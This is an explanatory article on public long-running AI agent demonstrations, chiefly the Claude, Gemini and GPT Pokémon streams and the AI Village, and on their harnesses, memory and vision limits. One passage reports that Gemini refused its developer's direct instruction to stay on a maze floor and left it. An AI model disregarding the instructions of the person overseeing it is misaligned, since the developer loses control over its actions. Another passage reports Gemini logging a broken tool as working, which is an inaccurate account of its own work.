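# Long-running public demonstrations of AI agents: the Pokémon playthroughs and the AI Village

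## What was run, by whom and why

Since February 2025, an AI company, a few independent developers and a small non-profit have run language models live in public for weeks or months at a stretch. In the best-known cases, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and OpenAI's GPT models played Pokémon Red and Pokémon Blue, two Game Boy games from 1996, on the streaming site Twitch. In the AI Village, which began in April 2025, a group of models share a chat room, and each has its own computer on which to pursue goals such as raising money for charity. These runs have left an unusually long and open record of what language models do when people mostly leave them alone with one job, though none of the runs was designed as a controlled experiment.

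### Models, agents and steps

A language model is a program that takes in text (and, for most of the models discussed here, images) and produces text. It reads and writes in tokens, units of roughly three quarters of an English word. A model can only respond with text on its own, so to make it act, a programmer runs it in a loop with other software. The software shows the model its situation, the model writes out some reasoning and picks an action, and the software carries out the action and shows the model the result. A language model running in such a loop is called an agent, and the software around it is called its harness.

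The AI Village's FAQ describes the loop for a desktop computer. The model replies with an action, such as clicking at certain screen coordinates. The Village's server clicks there and takes a screenshot, which goes into the model's next prompt. In the Pokémon streams, the action is pressing a Game Boy button.

A step is one round of reasoning followed by an action, though some projects call it an action or a turn. Step counts are hard to compare between projects because one developer may allow a single button press per step and another a whole string of them. They can also be misleading within one project. Claude Opus 4.7, which played in 2026, could queue longer sequences of presses than earlier Claude models. A commenter on *A year late, Claude finally beats Pokemon*, a post on the forum LessWrong, suspected that the model would have looked slower than its predecessor if measured in presses.

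The context window is the text and images that a model can take into account at one time. The model loses whatever falls outside it. A full game of Pokémon can run to tens of thousands of steps, far more than any of the models' windows could hold, so every project needed a way to carry information forward. Usually the agent writes notes for itself, or the harness replaces the older part of the record with a summary.

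### The Pokémon streams

Pokémon had drawn a crowd on Twitch before. In February 2014 an anonymous Australian programmer started Twitch Plays Pokémon, in which viewers typed button presses into the chat and a program entered them into Pokémon Red. The viewers finished the game in a little over 16 days. About 1.16 million people took part, and an average of more than 80,000 were watching at a time.

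That stream partly inspired David Hershey, who helps Anthropic's customers build their own agents. He started having Claude play Pokémon Red as a side project around June 2024, according to Engadget's *Claude isn’t a great Pokémon player, and that’s okay*. Others at the company had tried before. Hershey posted updates to an internal Slack channel and returned to the game each time Anthropic released a major new model.

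The early results were poor. Claude 3.0 Sonnet never got out of the house in Pallet Town where the story begins, according to Anthropic's *Claude's extended thinking* (2025). Hershey recalled in an interview with the MLOps Community that Claude 3.5 Sonnet left the house and then wandered about. The upgraded version of October 2024 got as far as picking up a starter Pokémon, the first creature a player owns. These small advances were partly due to Hershey's own work. He told Engadget that he spent an "ungodly number of hours tinkering" before Claude could leave home and find Professor Oak, who hands out the starter.

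Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, was the first version in which Hershey thought "you could squint and see signs of life." In Anthropic's test, it beat three of the game's eight gym leaders, the bosses whose badges mark a player's progress. Anthropic published that result on 24 February and opened the public stream, Claude Plays Pokémon, the next day. The stream started a new game. Later that week, The Information found that Claude had been in Mt. Moon, a cave that comes before the second badge, for at least a day.

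The audience was much smaller than in 2014. A few days in, BGR's *Claude AI Playing Pokemon Red Might Be Your Next Twitch Obsession* reported almost 2,000 viewers. People were still watching more than a year after the launch, when *A year late, Claude finally beats Pokemon* mentioned a thousand viewers late on a Friday night.

On 28 March 2025 Joel Zhang, a software engineer with no connection to Google, began streaming Gemini 2.5 Pro playing Pokémon Blue. According to the project page, *Gemini Plays Pokemon* (2025), Zhang chose Blue because Claude was already playing Red and because Blue was the first Pokémon game Zhang ever played. Zhang thought Claude's harness had many shortcomings and, unlike Hershey, set out to learn what Gemini could do with better tools. Google's technical report on the model, *Gemini 2.5* (2025), treats the first run as the live development of a harness, which Zhang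 changed whenever Gemini ran into difficulty. Zhang finalized the harness before the second run, and on 22 May restarted the game so that viewers could watch Gemini alongside the newly released Claude 4.

An outsider also started the Pokémon streams of OpenAI's models. A thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *Livestream*, announced a stream of the company's o3 model playing the game, and a reply there made clear that OpenAI had not set it up. GPT-5 also played later in 2025. Cost may help explain why such streams are rare. One poster in the thread estimated that o3 took in about 60,000 tokens per turn, the length of a short novel, often to produce a single button press. At OpenAI's list prices, the first 3,000 turns would have cost about $1,080.

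### The AI Village

The Village grew out of a proposal by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who forecasts AI progress. *Season recap of the village* describes his idea as giving 100 agents a computer each, letting each pursue its own goals in its own way, and streaming it all. AI Digest, a project that explains AI capabilities to the public, adopted the idea on a smaller scale. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison identifies the organisation behind the Village as Sage, a US non-profit.

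The AI Village opened on 1 April 2025 with four agents running for about two hours a day: Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o. Adam Binksmith's *Introducing the AI Village* describes the single shared goal they were given, to raise as much money for charity as they could. Kokotajlo had imagined agents choosing their own goals, and the organisers later allowed this from time to time. The Village also grew closer to the size he had imagined. In *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*, Christine Kozobarich, an outside observer, counted 27 agents running eight hours a day in 2026.

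Kokotajlo gave the project $100,000 in June 2025 and guessed that AI safety funders should be spending about $4 million a year on it. In *My pitch for the AI Village*, he argues that anyone who sees the pictures successive versions of Midjourney made from the same prompt grasps the progress at once, in a way that no table of scores can match. He argues that the Village would be a similar "qualitative benchmark" for agents, and that the public would make better decisions about agents if it could see what they do.

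Several readers disagreed, some because they thought the money would do more good in alignment research or direct campaigning. One doubted that the public would draw the intended lesson, since someone who looks in once and sees an agent lost in its own Google Docs may well conclude that agents are a dead end. Kokotajlo took most seriously the objection that any good test of ability also gives AI companies a target. Kokotajlo conceded the risk but answered that the same argument would count against METR and Apollo, which test models for dangerous abilities, and that anyone who approves of their work should probably approve of the Village too. The Pokémon streams partly support this worry. Hershey was already using the game to get to know each new Claude model, and Google described Zhang's runs in its own technical report, though neither fact shows that anyone trained a model to play better.

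### What ordinary tests left out

A benchmark is usually a fixed set of questions or tasks with a score at the end, and most are short. Hershey told Engadget he wanted to learn how Claude handles very long tasks. Dianne Na Penn, who led research for Anthropic's product team, told The Information that multiple-choice questions cannot show how well a model pursues a goal. She compared relying on them to judging how smart someone is from an SAT score.

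AI Digest had a similar complaint about standard benchmarks. In *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?*, Shoshannah Tekofsky wrote that they test narrow abilities in controlled settings, so they don't show what an agent does with an ambiguous goal, what it does when it gets stuck, or whether it starts making things up. In Shaastra's *How AI agents societies evolve*, Binksmith gave a more practical reason. People used to ask these systems small questions and now give them whole tasks, so someone should study how they behave over the long term.

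The organisers also wanted people to be able to watch. The Pokémon streams show the model's written reasoning beside the game. The Village's organisers had agents click around an ordinary screen partly because visitors can follow that more easily than lines of text. They ran the Village once, continuously, rather than repeating it under varied conditions, because they mainly wanted to show people what current models can do. With only one copy of each model and one history, nobody can tell whether an odd habit comes from the model or from something that happened to that copy earlier in the run. Tekofsky calls the Village's events "existence proofs", meaning that they show a behaviour can occur but give little indication of how often. Zhang asked viewers not to treat the Gemini stream as a benchmark.

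Earlier game-playing programs got good by playing one game an enormous number of times. The organisers of the Pokémon runs could fairly claim that nobody had drilled the models on the game. Anthropic had not trained Claude to play Pokémon, and Hershey could have programmed a route through the game but saw no point, since that would only have tested whether Claude follows instructions. But a model with no task-specific training can still know a lot about a game. Claude 3.7 Sonnet knew the names of the gym leaders and the order in which to fight them, because Pokémon Red is all over the internet text from which such models learn. The harnesses also helped, each in a different way.

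### The course of the game

Red and Blue have the same map and story but slightly different sets of creatures to catch. The player is a child who leaves Pallet Town with one Pokémon, catches others, and trains them by fighting. Battles are turn-based, and the player picks from a short menu: attack, use an item, switch to another creature or run away. Each of the eight gym leaders gives the player a badge when beaten. Between gyms, the player has to get through caves and buildings and complete errands, and the agents lost far more time on these than on fighting.

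Mt. Moon, a cave with several levels, separates the first badge from the second. Soon after the cave, the player has to visit Bill, a character who lives off the main path. Engadget reported that one of Claude's more promising early runs ended there because the model never worked out that it had to talk to him. Later, the player reaches the Rocket Hideout, a criminal gang's basement, where arrow tiles send the player spinning across the floor and the lift works only with a Lift Key. Silph Co. is an office tower with many floors and locked doors, which open with a Card Key found on the ground in an out-of-the-way room.

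The Safari Zone is a park that the player must leave after a fixed number of steps. The player has to go deep inside to find Surf, a move that lets a Pokémon carry the player across water, and a set of gold teeth, which a man in the nearby city will exchange for Strength, the move that pushes boulders. With Surf, the player can reach Cinnabar Island. The Secret Key to the island's gym is in a ruined mansion there, behind barriers controlled by switches that open some and close others. With all eight badges, the player can enter Victory Road, a cave where the player must push boulders onto floor switches to open the path. To finish the game, the player must then beat five trainers in a row: four experts called the Elite Four, followed by the player's childhood rival.

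The order can vary. A player can visit the Safari Zone before Silph Co., for example, and Zhang's two Gemini runs reached Cinnabar Island by different routes.

Children can finish Pokémon, and its simplicity is part of its appeal as a test for AI systems, even ones that can write software. As Futurism (2025) pointed out, the turn-based fights and short menus leave the player few options at any moment, and a slow model loses little by thinking for a minute before it presses a button. Reading the screen is harder. Julian Togelius, who studies games and AI at New York University, put that difficulty first in NYU's *AI models compete in classic Pokémon game challenge*: "What do these pixels mean?"

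Planning is hard because players find some items long before they need them. Nothing in the Safari Zone indicates that the gold teeth, which are traded for Strength, will matter in Victory Road, thousands of steps later. Claude Opus 4.5 left the park with Surf but without the teeth, although it had mentioned Strength beforehand, and much later it had to go back. The park also limits the number of steps, so a player who tries every path in turn will run out. In February 2025, Hershey expected Claude 3.7 Sonnet to have great trouble with the Safari Zone for that reason, if it ever got out of Mt. Moon: "optimal pathing is not what we're good at yet."

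## How a model is connected to the game

A Game Boy draws its screen about 60 times a second and responds to eight buttons, while a language model writes a response and then stops. To connect them, developers run the game in an emulator, a program that imitates the console on an ordinary computer. Separate software, the harness, captures the screen, sends button presses and reads the game's memory, which holds the player's exact position, the health of each Pokémon and the layout of the current map. The harness's developer chooses how much of this information to pass to the model, and in what form.

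*Continual Harness* (Karten, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) divides a harness into four components. The system prompt contains the instructions the model receives at every step. Memory is stored text that persists beyond the context window. Skills are ready-made routines the model can call, such as a route finder, and sub-agents are additional copies of a model, each with a narrower job. Zhang is the developer of the Gemini stream, whose first harness relied heavily on sub-agents. Hershey gave Claude much less of this kind of help.

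### One step from start to finish

The harness first assembles a prompt. Claude's contains the standing instructions, its notes, a summary of earlier play, a record of the latest steps and descriptions of its tools, which are commands that the model writes in a fixed format and the harness runs. A language model keeps nothing from one call to the next, so the harness sends the whole prompt each time, which is why o3's turns were so expensive.

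Claude then writes its reasoning, often several paragraphs, and ends with a tool call. To press buttons, it writes a list such as Up, Up, Right, A, which can include pauses. The harness sends the presses to the emulator and waits for the game to respond. Then it takes a new screenshot, reads the game's memory again and adds both to the record, so the prompt for the next action includes the result of the last one.

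If the harness takes the screenshot too early, the model may see a character halfway between two squares, or half a line of dialogue. In their experiments, Karten and colleagues advanced the emulator 120 frames, about two seconds, between decisions so that animations could finish.

A moment from the first Claude stream shows how Claude used game data, screenshots and its own notes together. Claude had reached Cerulean City with a badly hurt team and wanted to heal it at the Pokémon Center. The game data showed the player at coordinates (21, 26) and the Pikachu with 10 of its 36 hit points. The screenshot showed a building. Claude had written in its notes that the Pokémon Center had a blue roof and occupied a block of squares at that spot, and that the player was standing at the entrance.

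Claude then tried to walk in, but nothing happened because the building was an ordinary house. It needed a few more steps to work this out. The harness had read the correct position and hit points from the game's memory, but that data didn't identify the building. Claude had misidentified it from the picture and saved the mistake in its notes, which were then included in every prompt. It could only find the error by noticing that its actions had no effect.

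### Claude's harness

Hershey described the early harness in MLOps Community's *Claude Plays Pokémon* (2025), an interview recorded a few days into the stream. Claude had three tools. One pressed buttons, one edited the notes, and the third, the navigator, walked the player to a square Claude chose on the screen.

After each action, Claude received a screenshot and a block of text listing the player's location and coordinates, money, badges and items, and the level, health and moves of each Pokémon. An overlay on the screenshot marked the squares where the player could walk, with their coordinates. This spared Claude from having to tell floor from wall, so Hershey's description of the navigator as "the only simplification we really make" slightly understates the help Claude received.

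The navigator is ordinary code. Claude names a square, and the code finds the shortest walkable route and presses the buttons. If there is no route, Claude gets an error message explaining why. The tool's main limitation is that it only reaches squares on the screen. A Game Boy screen shows ten squares across and nine down, with the player near the middle, so Claude can't choose a square more than five columns or four rows away. To cross a cave, it has to pick a direction repeatedly without seeing the whole cave.

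Claude's memory consisted of summaries and notes. About every 30 actions, Claude wrote a summary of its recent actions, and the harness replaced the full record with it. The notes stayed in the prompt throughout, in sections for current status, progress, objectives and inventory, and only Claude could change them. Hershey added the notes because a summary meant to carry everything forward keeps growing. By the time of the interview, about three days in, Claude had taken 16,884 actions and, at 30 actions per summary, had condensed its history more than 550 times.

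After each summary, a second copy of the model, known to viewers as Critic Claude, checked the notes for contradictions, outdated entries and gaps, and sent its comments to the Claude that was playing. The system prompt was mostly advice on using the tools, with a few reminders, including one that Claude should not trust what it already knew about Pokémon.

*Is Gemini now better than Claude at Pokémon?* (2025), a LessWrong post, quotes Hershey as saying of the harness, "I explicitly have tried not to 'hyper engineer' this." He added that it would be trivial to write a better program for beating the game with Claude somewhere in the loop. The post's author doubted that it would be trivial, but pointed out that a small neural network, trained by trial and error on Pokémon Red, had already finished the game that February. A commenter mentioned an older scripted bot that could finish it in under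 two hours.

He also found that help could become outdated. He had filled the prompt with what he called band-aids to stop earlier models from making particular mistakes. When a new model arrived, his most common change was to delete them, and he told MLOps Community that the new model then played much better.

### How Claude's harness changed

Hershey's team keeps a document listing the changes made for each model. Joshua Levine, a commenter on LessWrong, posted part of the entry for Claude Opus 4.5, which began playing in late 2025. The navigator could now cross water with Surf. No earlier Claude had got far enough to need this. It could also use the side entrances to gates, the small buildings that separate some routes from towns.

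Two further changes concerned the arrow tiles in the Rocket Hideout. Until then, the navigator could plan a path straight over one, and Claude could not tell why it had ended up somewhere else. Hershey had the navigator treat arrow tiles and teleport tiles as obstacles. If Claude stepped on an arrow on purpose, the harness now waited for the player to stop moving before taking the next screenshot. Claude still had to solve the maze, but the version Opus 4.5 got through was slightly easier than the one that had held up earlier Claudes for months.

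The version for Opus 4.7, in 2026, added two visual tools. One lets Claude enlarge part of the screen. The enlargement contains no new information, but language models often make out details better that way. The other lets Claude store screenshots, or parts of them, to look at later. This was of some use in Cerulean City, where Opus 4.7 walked past the Pokémon Center, thinking that a blue roof meant a shop. When it reached the real shop, it was briefly confused, then used a stored screenshot to work out which building it had passed.

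Claude could also now press A several times in one step during dialogue and menus, which let it escape more quickly from the wild Pokémon that interrupt a walk through a cave. One regular viewer suspected that this change helped more than the zoom tool, which Claude rarely used in the hardest parts of the game.

Over the same period, Hershey removed the hints that helped the model interpret the screen, much of the general advice in the prompt, and Critic Claude. He also lifted limits on the note files and button presses, which he had originally set to prevent mistakes. Opus 4.7 therefore had better tools and less guidance than its predecessors. Nobody has run the older models on the newer harness to see which change mattered more.

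When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it announced that the model had completed Pokémon FireRed, a remake of Pokémon Red, from screenshots alone, without maps, navigation aids or extra data from the game. The blog post *i replicated the vision only pokemon run anthropic showcased* points out that Anthropic called the harness minimal without defining the word, published no code, and didn't report the step count, cost or number of attempts.

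### Gemini's harness

Zhang's harness for Pokémon Blue runs the same cycle with one extra option. *Gemini Plays Pokemon* explains that Gemini can choose the next button itself or hand the problem to a specialised copy of Gemini. Like Claude, it receives a screenshot with a grid over it and selected data from the game's memory, but it gets more of that data than Claude does and more detailed text labels on the screen.

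The biggest difference is the map. The harness keeps a text map in the context and adds each tile Gemini uncovers. Each entry gives the tile's coordinates, its type (such as ground, water, grass, an arrow tile or a tree the player can cut down) and how many times Gemini has visited it. For doors and stairs, the entry also includes the destination. Unexplored tiles stay hidden, and the system prompt includes an instruction to explore. Viewers see a picture of this map above the game, but Gemini gets only the text.

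Some viewers considered the map cheating. Zhang answered that people build a map in their heads as they play, which language models cannot yet do on their own, so the harness only makes up for this. That is a fair defence of the part that records where Gemini has been. It is a weaker defence of the tile types, because the harness reads them from the game's memory, whereas a human player has to recognise water by looking at it.

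Every 100 turns, a summary replaces the full record of Gemini's history, and every 1,000 turns the harness condenses the accumulated summaries. In the Blue runs, Gemini had no notebook of its own, and Zhang listed one only as a possible addition. But it did keep a primary, a secondary and a tertiary goal, along with plans for exploring, preparing for fights, choosing a team and dealing with problems.

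Every 25 turns another copy of Gemini, which Zhang named Guidance Gemini, reviewed the last 100 actions, pointed out mistakes and wrote a "Walkthrough" of what to do next. Zhang had decided that providing a published guide would be unfair, so Guidance Gemini relied on what the model remembered from its training, which was often wrong or incomplete. Its reviews could therefore introduce false ideas as well as remove them.

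Two more copies handled puzzles. The pathfinder planned routes, usually by working through a breadth-first search in its reasoning. This method lists every square one move from the player, then every square two moves away, and so on until it reaches the target. The shortest route is the chain of squares that led there. A conventional program does this almost instantly and without error, but Zhang did not give the pathfinder one, so it had to search in words and check the result against the map.

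The boulder puzzle strategist did the same for Victory Road. Its prompt explained how boulders move and how to check a solution, and the strategist tried out sequences of pushes in its reasoning. Gemini itself wrote most of the text of both prompts. Starting with a fresh context probably accounted for part of the benefit. During normal play, Gemini could get stuck for a long time on the arrow maze on the third basement floor of the Rocket Hideout, but the pathfinder could solve it in one attempt when its context contained the whole puzzle and not too much else.

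*Is Gemini now better than Claude at Pokémon?* tentatively rates Claude's navigation tool above Gemini's because it always reaches any valid square on the screen. One commenter strongly disagreed, arguing that Gemini's pathfinder could target a place halfway across the map, as long as the route stayed on explored ground, and could cross a familiar maze in a turn or two. The commenter said Claude might spend all day in the same maze and lose track of its goal. The commenter has the better case for caves and mazes, where the hard part is choosing a direction over many screens and a tool with a range of five squares doesn't help.

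### Changes during Gemini's runs

Zhang built much of this while Gemini was playing. Zhang added the pathfinder on 14 April 2025, while Gemini was struggling with the Rocket Hideout maze, and the boulder strategist after Gemini had solved two of the four Victory Road puzzles and was making slow progress on the others. When Gemini began inventing routes between the floors of buildings, Zhang edited the prompt to discourage it from planning across floors.

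Zhang maintained that these changes improved Gemini's general reasoning and, with one exception, contained no specific hints. Because of a bug in the game, the player has to talk to a certain guard twice to get the Lift Key in the Rocket Hideout, and Zhang told Gemini this. *Is Gemini now better than Claude at Pokémon?* mentions another specific hint from the same building. Zhang directly told Gemini to stay on the third basement floor and solve the maze, but Gemini refused and left the floor, so the instruction did not help.

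*Gemini Plays Pokemon* reasonably points out that Claude's harness went through similar refinement before anyone could watch. For the second run, Zhang promised to step in only if a limitation of the system made progress impossible, and then to restart the run. Zhang also told Gemini to act like someone new to Pokémon and disregard what it remembered, because it had mixed up Blue with later games in the first run.

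A harness can also create problems that the game doesn't have. On Cycling Road, a slope constantly pulls the player south. A player can leave two of its squares only by entering several presses very quickly, which was impossible with the delay between presses in Zhang's harness. Gemini landed on one of these squares and spent four hours trying to walk out, dig out and use an escape item before it escaped with Fly, a move that carries the player to any town already visited. This solution wouldn't be in any walkthrough, since nobody playing on a real Game Boy gets stuck there.

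For the next game, Yellow Legacy, a fan-made version of Pokémon Yellow, Zhang stopped writing the helpers by hand. Karten and colleagues report that Gemini instead had general tools for defining its own sub-agents, running code and editing a notepad. Gemini built route finders and battle advisers without being told to. It also discovered that a tool's output could go straight to the buttons, and turned this loophole into a general way to enter long sequences of presses.

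More freedom also created new ways to fail. On 29 August 2025, Gemini was trying to Fly to the Power Plant and wrote a tool to find it in the list of destinations. To run the tool, Gemini had to enter "tool" where a button name would normally go, but it entered "Down". The harness pressed Down without running the tool and returned no error, and Gemini recorded that the tool was working. It sent the same faulty command 842 times during a stall of 1,003 turns, which lasted about three and a half hours. The stall ended when Gemini had scrolled through every city and returned to Lavender Town, where it had started, without finding the Power Plant, which was not on the list. Claude's navigator returns a message explaining why it failed, and a similar one-line message might have prevented most of Gemini's stall.

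By early 2026 Zhang had removed far more. Gemini finished Blue again without the text map, the two ready-made helpers or advance information about which tiles it could walk on. It could still write Python programs to find its own routes.

### The GPT harness

The developer of the GPT streams, known as Clad3815, has published code for a version that plays FireRed. MeshKore's directory entry for the project, *gpt-play-pokemon-firered* (2026), lists it as a Python program with a live web page for following the game.

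The basic design resembles the others. *Livestream* announced that viewers could see o3 plan its next move, explain its reasoning, study the map visually and save information to memory. When GPT-5 took over, it worked from screenshots and a simplified minimap that showed its position and helped it remember places, according to Mein-MMO's *ChatGPT has been playing Pokémon on the GameBoy for a week*. Viewers could also see its next goals, items and Pokémon. GPT-5 examined its mistakes in its written reasoning and changed its approach as it played.

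### What the parts make up for

*Is Gemini now better than Claude at Pokémon?* reports a friend's trials in which models from all three companies, given almost no harness, had trouble leaving the bedroom where the game begins. The trials used a stripped-down version of Claude's harness that Hershey had released to the public. According to *Research Notes* (2025), the tester suspected that the models' main problems were sight and memory, and so added a way for them to attach permanent labels to places on the map, such as a note on where a door led. The labels appeared both in the text and on the screenshot. They helped immediately, but only a little. Claude no longer forgot that it had already seen the Pokémon Center, though it could still get lost on the way to the door.

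The labels dealt with two weaknesses at once, as do several parts of the larger harnesses. For example, Gemini's text map means the model doesn't have to read the terrain off the screen or remember where it has been. The table compares Claude's harness from early 2025, Gemini's from the Blue runs of that year, and the GPT harness from the o3 and GPT-5 streams.

| Part | Claude | Gemini | GPT | Weakness it makes up for |
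|---|---|---|---|---|
| View of the game | Screenshot with coordinates and walkable squares; position, team and items as text | Screenshot with a grid and detailed labels; position, team and map data as text | Screenshots | Misreading small, pixelated graphics |
| Finding the way | Code that walks to a chosen square on the screen | Text map of explored tiles; separate copies of Gemini for routes and boulder puzzles | Minimap | Poor sense of space, especially beyond the current screen |
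| Memory | Notes that Claude edits; summary about every 30 actions | Summary every 100 turns, condensed again every 1,000 | Information the model saves to memory | A context window too small for the whole game |
| Goals | A section of the notes | Three ranked goals and several supporting plans | A list of the next goals | Losing sight of a distant aim during a local problem |
| Review | A second copy checks the notes after each summary | A second copy comments every 25 turns | The model criticises its own play as it reasons | Failing to notice mistakes and repeating them |

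## Reading the screen and finding a route

In April 2025, OpenAI's o3 was very good at working out where a photograph was taken, but it usually couldn't find the stairs in the bedroom where Pokémon Red begins. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 82% on MMMU, a test of college-level questions about charts, diagrams and other pictures, but it could only occasionally pick up anything useful from the raw pixels of a Game Boy screen.

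In Pokémon, a move called Cut removes certain small trees that block a path. To use it, a model has to recognise that such a tree looks different from the ones around it, and notice it when it needs a way through. It then needs spatial reasoning to work out which square to stand on, which way to face and whether the path beyond leads anywhere useful. Someone watching the stream can't easily tell which of these steps failed, because in each case the character wanders up and down near a tree.

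### Why pixel graphics were hard

A Game Boy screen is 160 pixels wide and 144 high, and each map square is 16 pixels by 16. A person, a tree or a flight of stairs has to fit into one or two squares. People who have never seen the game can usually read the screen anyway, and *Research Notes* raises the question of why, given that nothing in real life is made of pixel art.

One commenter there blamed the training data, having found that an earlier OpenAI model missed even glaring layout errors in screenshots of web pages. The commenter thought the likely causes were that the training images were mostly photographs and that models shrink a picture before reading it, which blurs small text. The shrinking can't explain much about Pokémon, since a whole Game Boy screen fits inside the 224-by-224-pixel format that the commenter gave as a common input size. A shortage of screenshots in the training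 data is more plausible, though another reader found even that odd, given how many game screens are available online.

The trouble extended beyond pixel art. A third commenter had asked several models to describe a machined metal part, and they overlooked holes and flat faces or invented holes. Some of the same models matched human experts on MMMU, so a high score on that kind of test evidently doesn't guarantee that a model can accurately describe an unfamiliar object it is shown.

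Training on a game's screens seems to help a model read them a great deal. In *Where It Breaks* (2026), researchers adapted a model to the screens of a Pac-Man game and had it copy out the maze, square by square, from 24 screenshots. Over three attempts at each screenshot, it got 37,797 of 37,800 squares right. All the screenshots showed one maze that the model already knew, so the result is little evidence of how well it would read a new game. But it shows that a model can read blocky graphics almost perfectly once it has trained on them.

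### Taking the pictures away

For part of Gemini's first run through Pokémon Blue, Zhang removed every image from the model's context and left only the text. Gemini played about as well as before.

The screenshot added little because the harness's text map already identified every explored tile, including cuttable trees. A commenter on *Research Notes* said they had never seen Gemini use its vision on the stream. Vision therefore contributed very little to the first completed game.

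The test shows that Gemini didn't need the pictures when it had the text. Gemini wasn't tested with the pictures alone, so the result doesn't show that it couldn't see at all. The test also covered just one stretch of the game, and "about as well" was a judgement unsupported by step counts. The same commenter reported that Gemini sometimes picked out the right tree in a plain screenshot, which Claude 3.7 Sonnet never did.

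### Three models in one harness

The trials in *Research Notes* come closer to a fair comparison, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 all played Pokémon Red in nearly the same harness. The stairs in the opening bedroom are at the back right. Claude, Gemini and usually o3 headed straight for the bed in the lower left or the plant in the lower right, confidently stating that the stairs were there. They typically wandered around the room for 50 to 70 actions before stumbling on the real stairs. On one attempt o3 went directly to the stairs, but then got stuck for a while at the front door.

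Later, in Viridian Forest, the tester asked Claude to draw its surroundings using text characters. Claude was standing in tall grass, which the player can walk through, but it drew something close to solid forest.

The harness helped the models with all of this by colouring impassable squares red, passable squares light blue and people dark red. Without the colours, the models spent much of their time trying to walk through walls. The colours made this less common, but Gemini and Claude would still label open ground as a building and pace up and down looking for its door. Sometimes, after a couple of hundred actions outside a real building, a model would write that it had looked carefully and could see the door, then walk straight in. The door had been visible the whole time, so recognition can't have been the only problem.

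A commenter running Google's smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash on FireRed noticed something similar. Mentioning a feature, such as the red mat that marks a building's exit, was often enough to make the model "see" it and use it properly, even if the hint didn't include its location.

The same commenter gave an unusually clear example of bad spatial reasoning. Gemini Flash correctly wrote that it was at (8,2) and that the person it wanted to talk to was below it, at (8,3), but then decided to move up to (8,1).

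Permanent map labels, one of the tester's workarounds for these weaknesses, helped a little, but the models rarely placed any until the prompt included a stern instruction to label each door or staircase after using it. Without that instruction, they did not predict that the labels would matter later. Occasionally a model labelled a bare patch of ground as an entrance, and the mistake could distract it for hundreds of actions.

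Coloured boxes were added next. Green ones marked the squares the model had visited recently. If it went too long without progress, blue ones appeared on every square it had ever visited, to nudge it towards new ground. The models mostly ignored them. Claude did better in Viridian Forest once the prompt told it to use the blue boxes for a depth-first search, which means following one branch of a maze to its end, then returning to the last junction to try the next. It made a credible attempt but lost confidence just short of the exit.

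The text maps the models drew were useless, with inconsistent coordinates and the wrong orientation. The tester then replaced the screenshot with an accurate map of the walls, taken from the game's memory, but hardly any model could turn even that into a usable plan of the area. This is the best evidence from the trials that poor vision was only part of the problem, since the models had no image to misread.

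Still, the failure depended on how the task was set up. Zhang's pathfinder, whose only task was planning routes, often found paths of up to 50 moves from a text map, and in extreme cases 150.

### What Opus 4.5 saw and what it noticed

By late 2025, recognition had improved a great deal. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet was new, models had trouble locating the three Poké Balls on Professor Oak's table, and some picked the wrong starter by accident. Claude Opus 4.5 easily located the balls and spotted doors. It identified gyms, shops and Pokémon Centers as soon as they came into view, and could even pick out the gym leader Erika from a room full of similar figures.

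Some readers of a viewer's account wondered whether Anthropic had simply trained the model on more pictures of Pokémon. That may partly explain the improvement, but earlier Claude models also knew who the gym leader Erika was, and this knowledge helped them little because they couldn't tell what was on the screen.

Then Opus 4.5 reached the outside of Erika's gym, where a cuttable tree blocks the way. It spent about four days, or roughly 8,000 steps, walking around the top of the building looking for an open path. It tried to walk through walls. It correctly identified Cut as part of getting in, but tried to use it on the roof. Eventually it left for the Rocket Hideout and other errands. When it came back, more than 13,000 steps later, it found the right tree almost immediately.

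The viewer who recorded the episode also saw Claude walk past the tree while looking for an open path, then notice it a few minutes later on the way back, after it had given up on finding one. Whether Claude noticed the tree seems to have depended more on what it was looking for than on what was on the screen. Claude then took a few more hours to notice the similar trees inside the gym that stood between it and Erika.

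Claude spent about 9,000 of its steps away from the gym at a single spot in the Rocket Hideout. The only way forward was over two left-pointing arrow tiles just beside the player, but Claude knew that its destination, the lift, was somewhere to the right. It came to this spot dozens of times and showed signs of noticing the arrows on fewer than five of those visits. It also kept trying to step onto green boxes as though they were arrow tiles, although it could usually tell the two apart when it was further from its goal. At times it mistook a stretch of grey wall for the lift.

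The viewer compared this to inattentional blindness. In a well-known psychology experiment, people counting basketball passes in a film often fail to notice someone in a gorilla suit walking through the game. The comparison describes Claude's behaviour well. The viewer also guessed from watching the stream that mechanisms inside the model filter out whatever seems irrelevant to the current goal. But viewers could see only Claude's written reasoning, and a model may register something in an image without writing about it.

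Better vision alone would probably not have fixed the problem. In Silph Co., Opus 4.5 kept passing over the Card Key it needed, even though the harness put a small text label on it. The model treated items on the ground as worthless, so it ignored both the label and the picture.

### The switches in Victory Road

The boulder puzzles in Victory Road tested all of these abilities together. Opus 4.5 reached the cave but couldn't identify the switches, which appear as small circular markings on the floor, so it pushed the boulders around more or less blindly. Two weeks later Anthropic released Opus 4.6, and the stream started a new game.

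Opus 4.6 got to Victory Road in about 30,000 steps, far fewer than its predecessor, but was stuck in the same place for months. It solved the first puzzle by pushing the boulder onto every tile it could reach until something happened. That method gets worse with each puzzle because the later ones have many more tiles to try, and Opus 4.6 began to doubt that there was a switch.

Viewers assumed that Hershey had given Opus 4.7 its zoom tool because of the switches, but the model could see them without it.

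According to one regular viewer, Opus 4.6 could see perfectly well that the switch tile looked different from the rest, and Opus 4.5 probably could too. The viewer therefore disagreed that the earlier models failed because of poor vision and that a later model succeeded because it saw better. Opus 4.6 considered various ideas about what the tile was but made strangely little effort to find out. It often mistook the switch for an item, which it tended to ignore, and at other times dismissed it as floor decoration. Occasionally it suggested that the tile might be a switch and pushed the boulder there on purpose. At one point it had a note describing what a switch looked like, which helped with later puzzles until it deleted the note while tidying its memory.

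The viewer mainly criticized Opus 4.6's strategy. A child playing in the 1990s didn't know what the switches looked like either, but someone who has to push a boulder onto a particular tile will look for one that stands out before pushing anything. Opus 4.6 sometimes came up with this idea, then turned to a ladder and went back to trying positions at random. The viewer acknowledged that visual memory also mattered, since a child who has reached Victory Road remembers what items look like and can tell that a switch isn't one, while Opus 4.6 could not.

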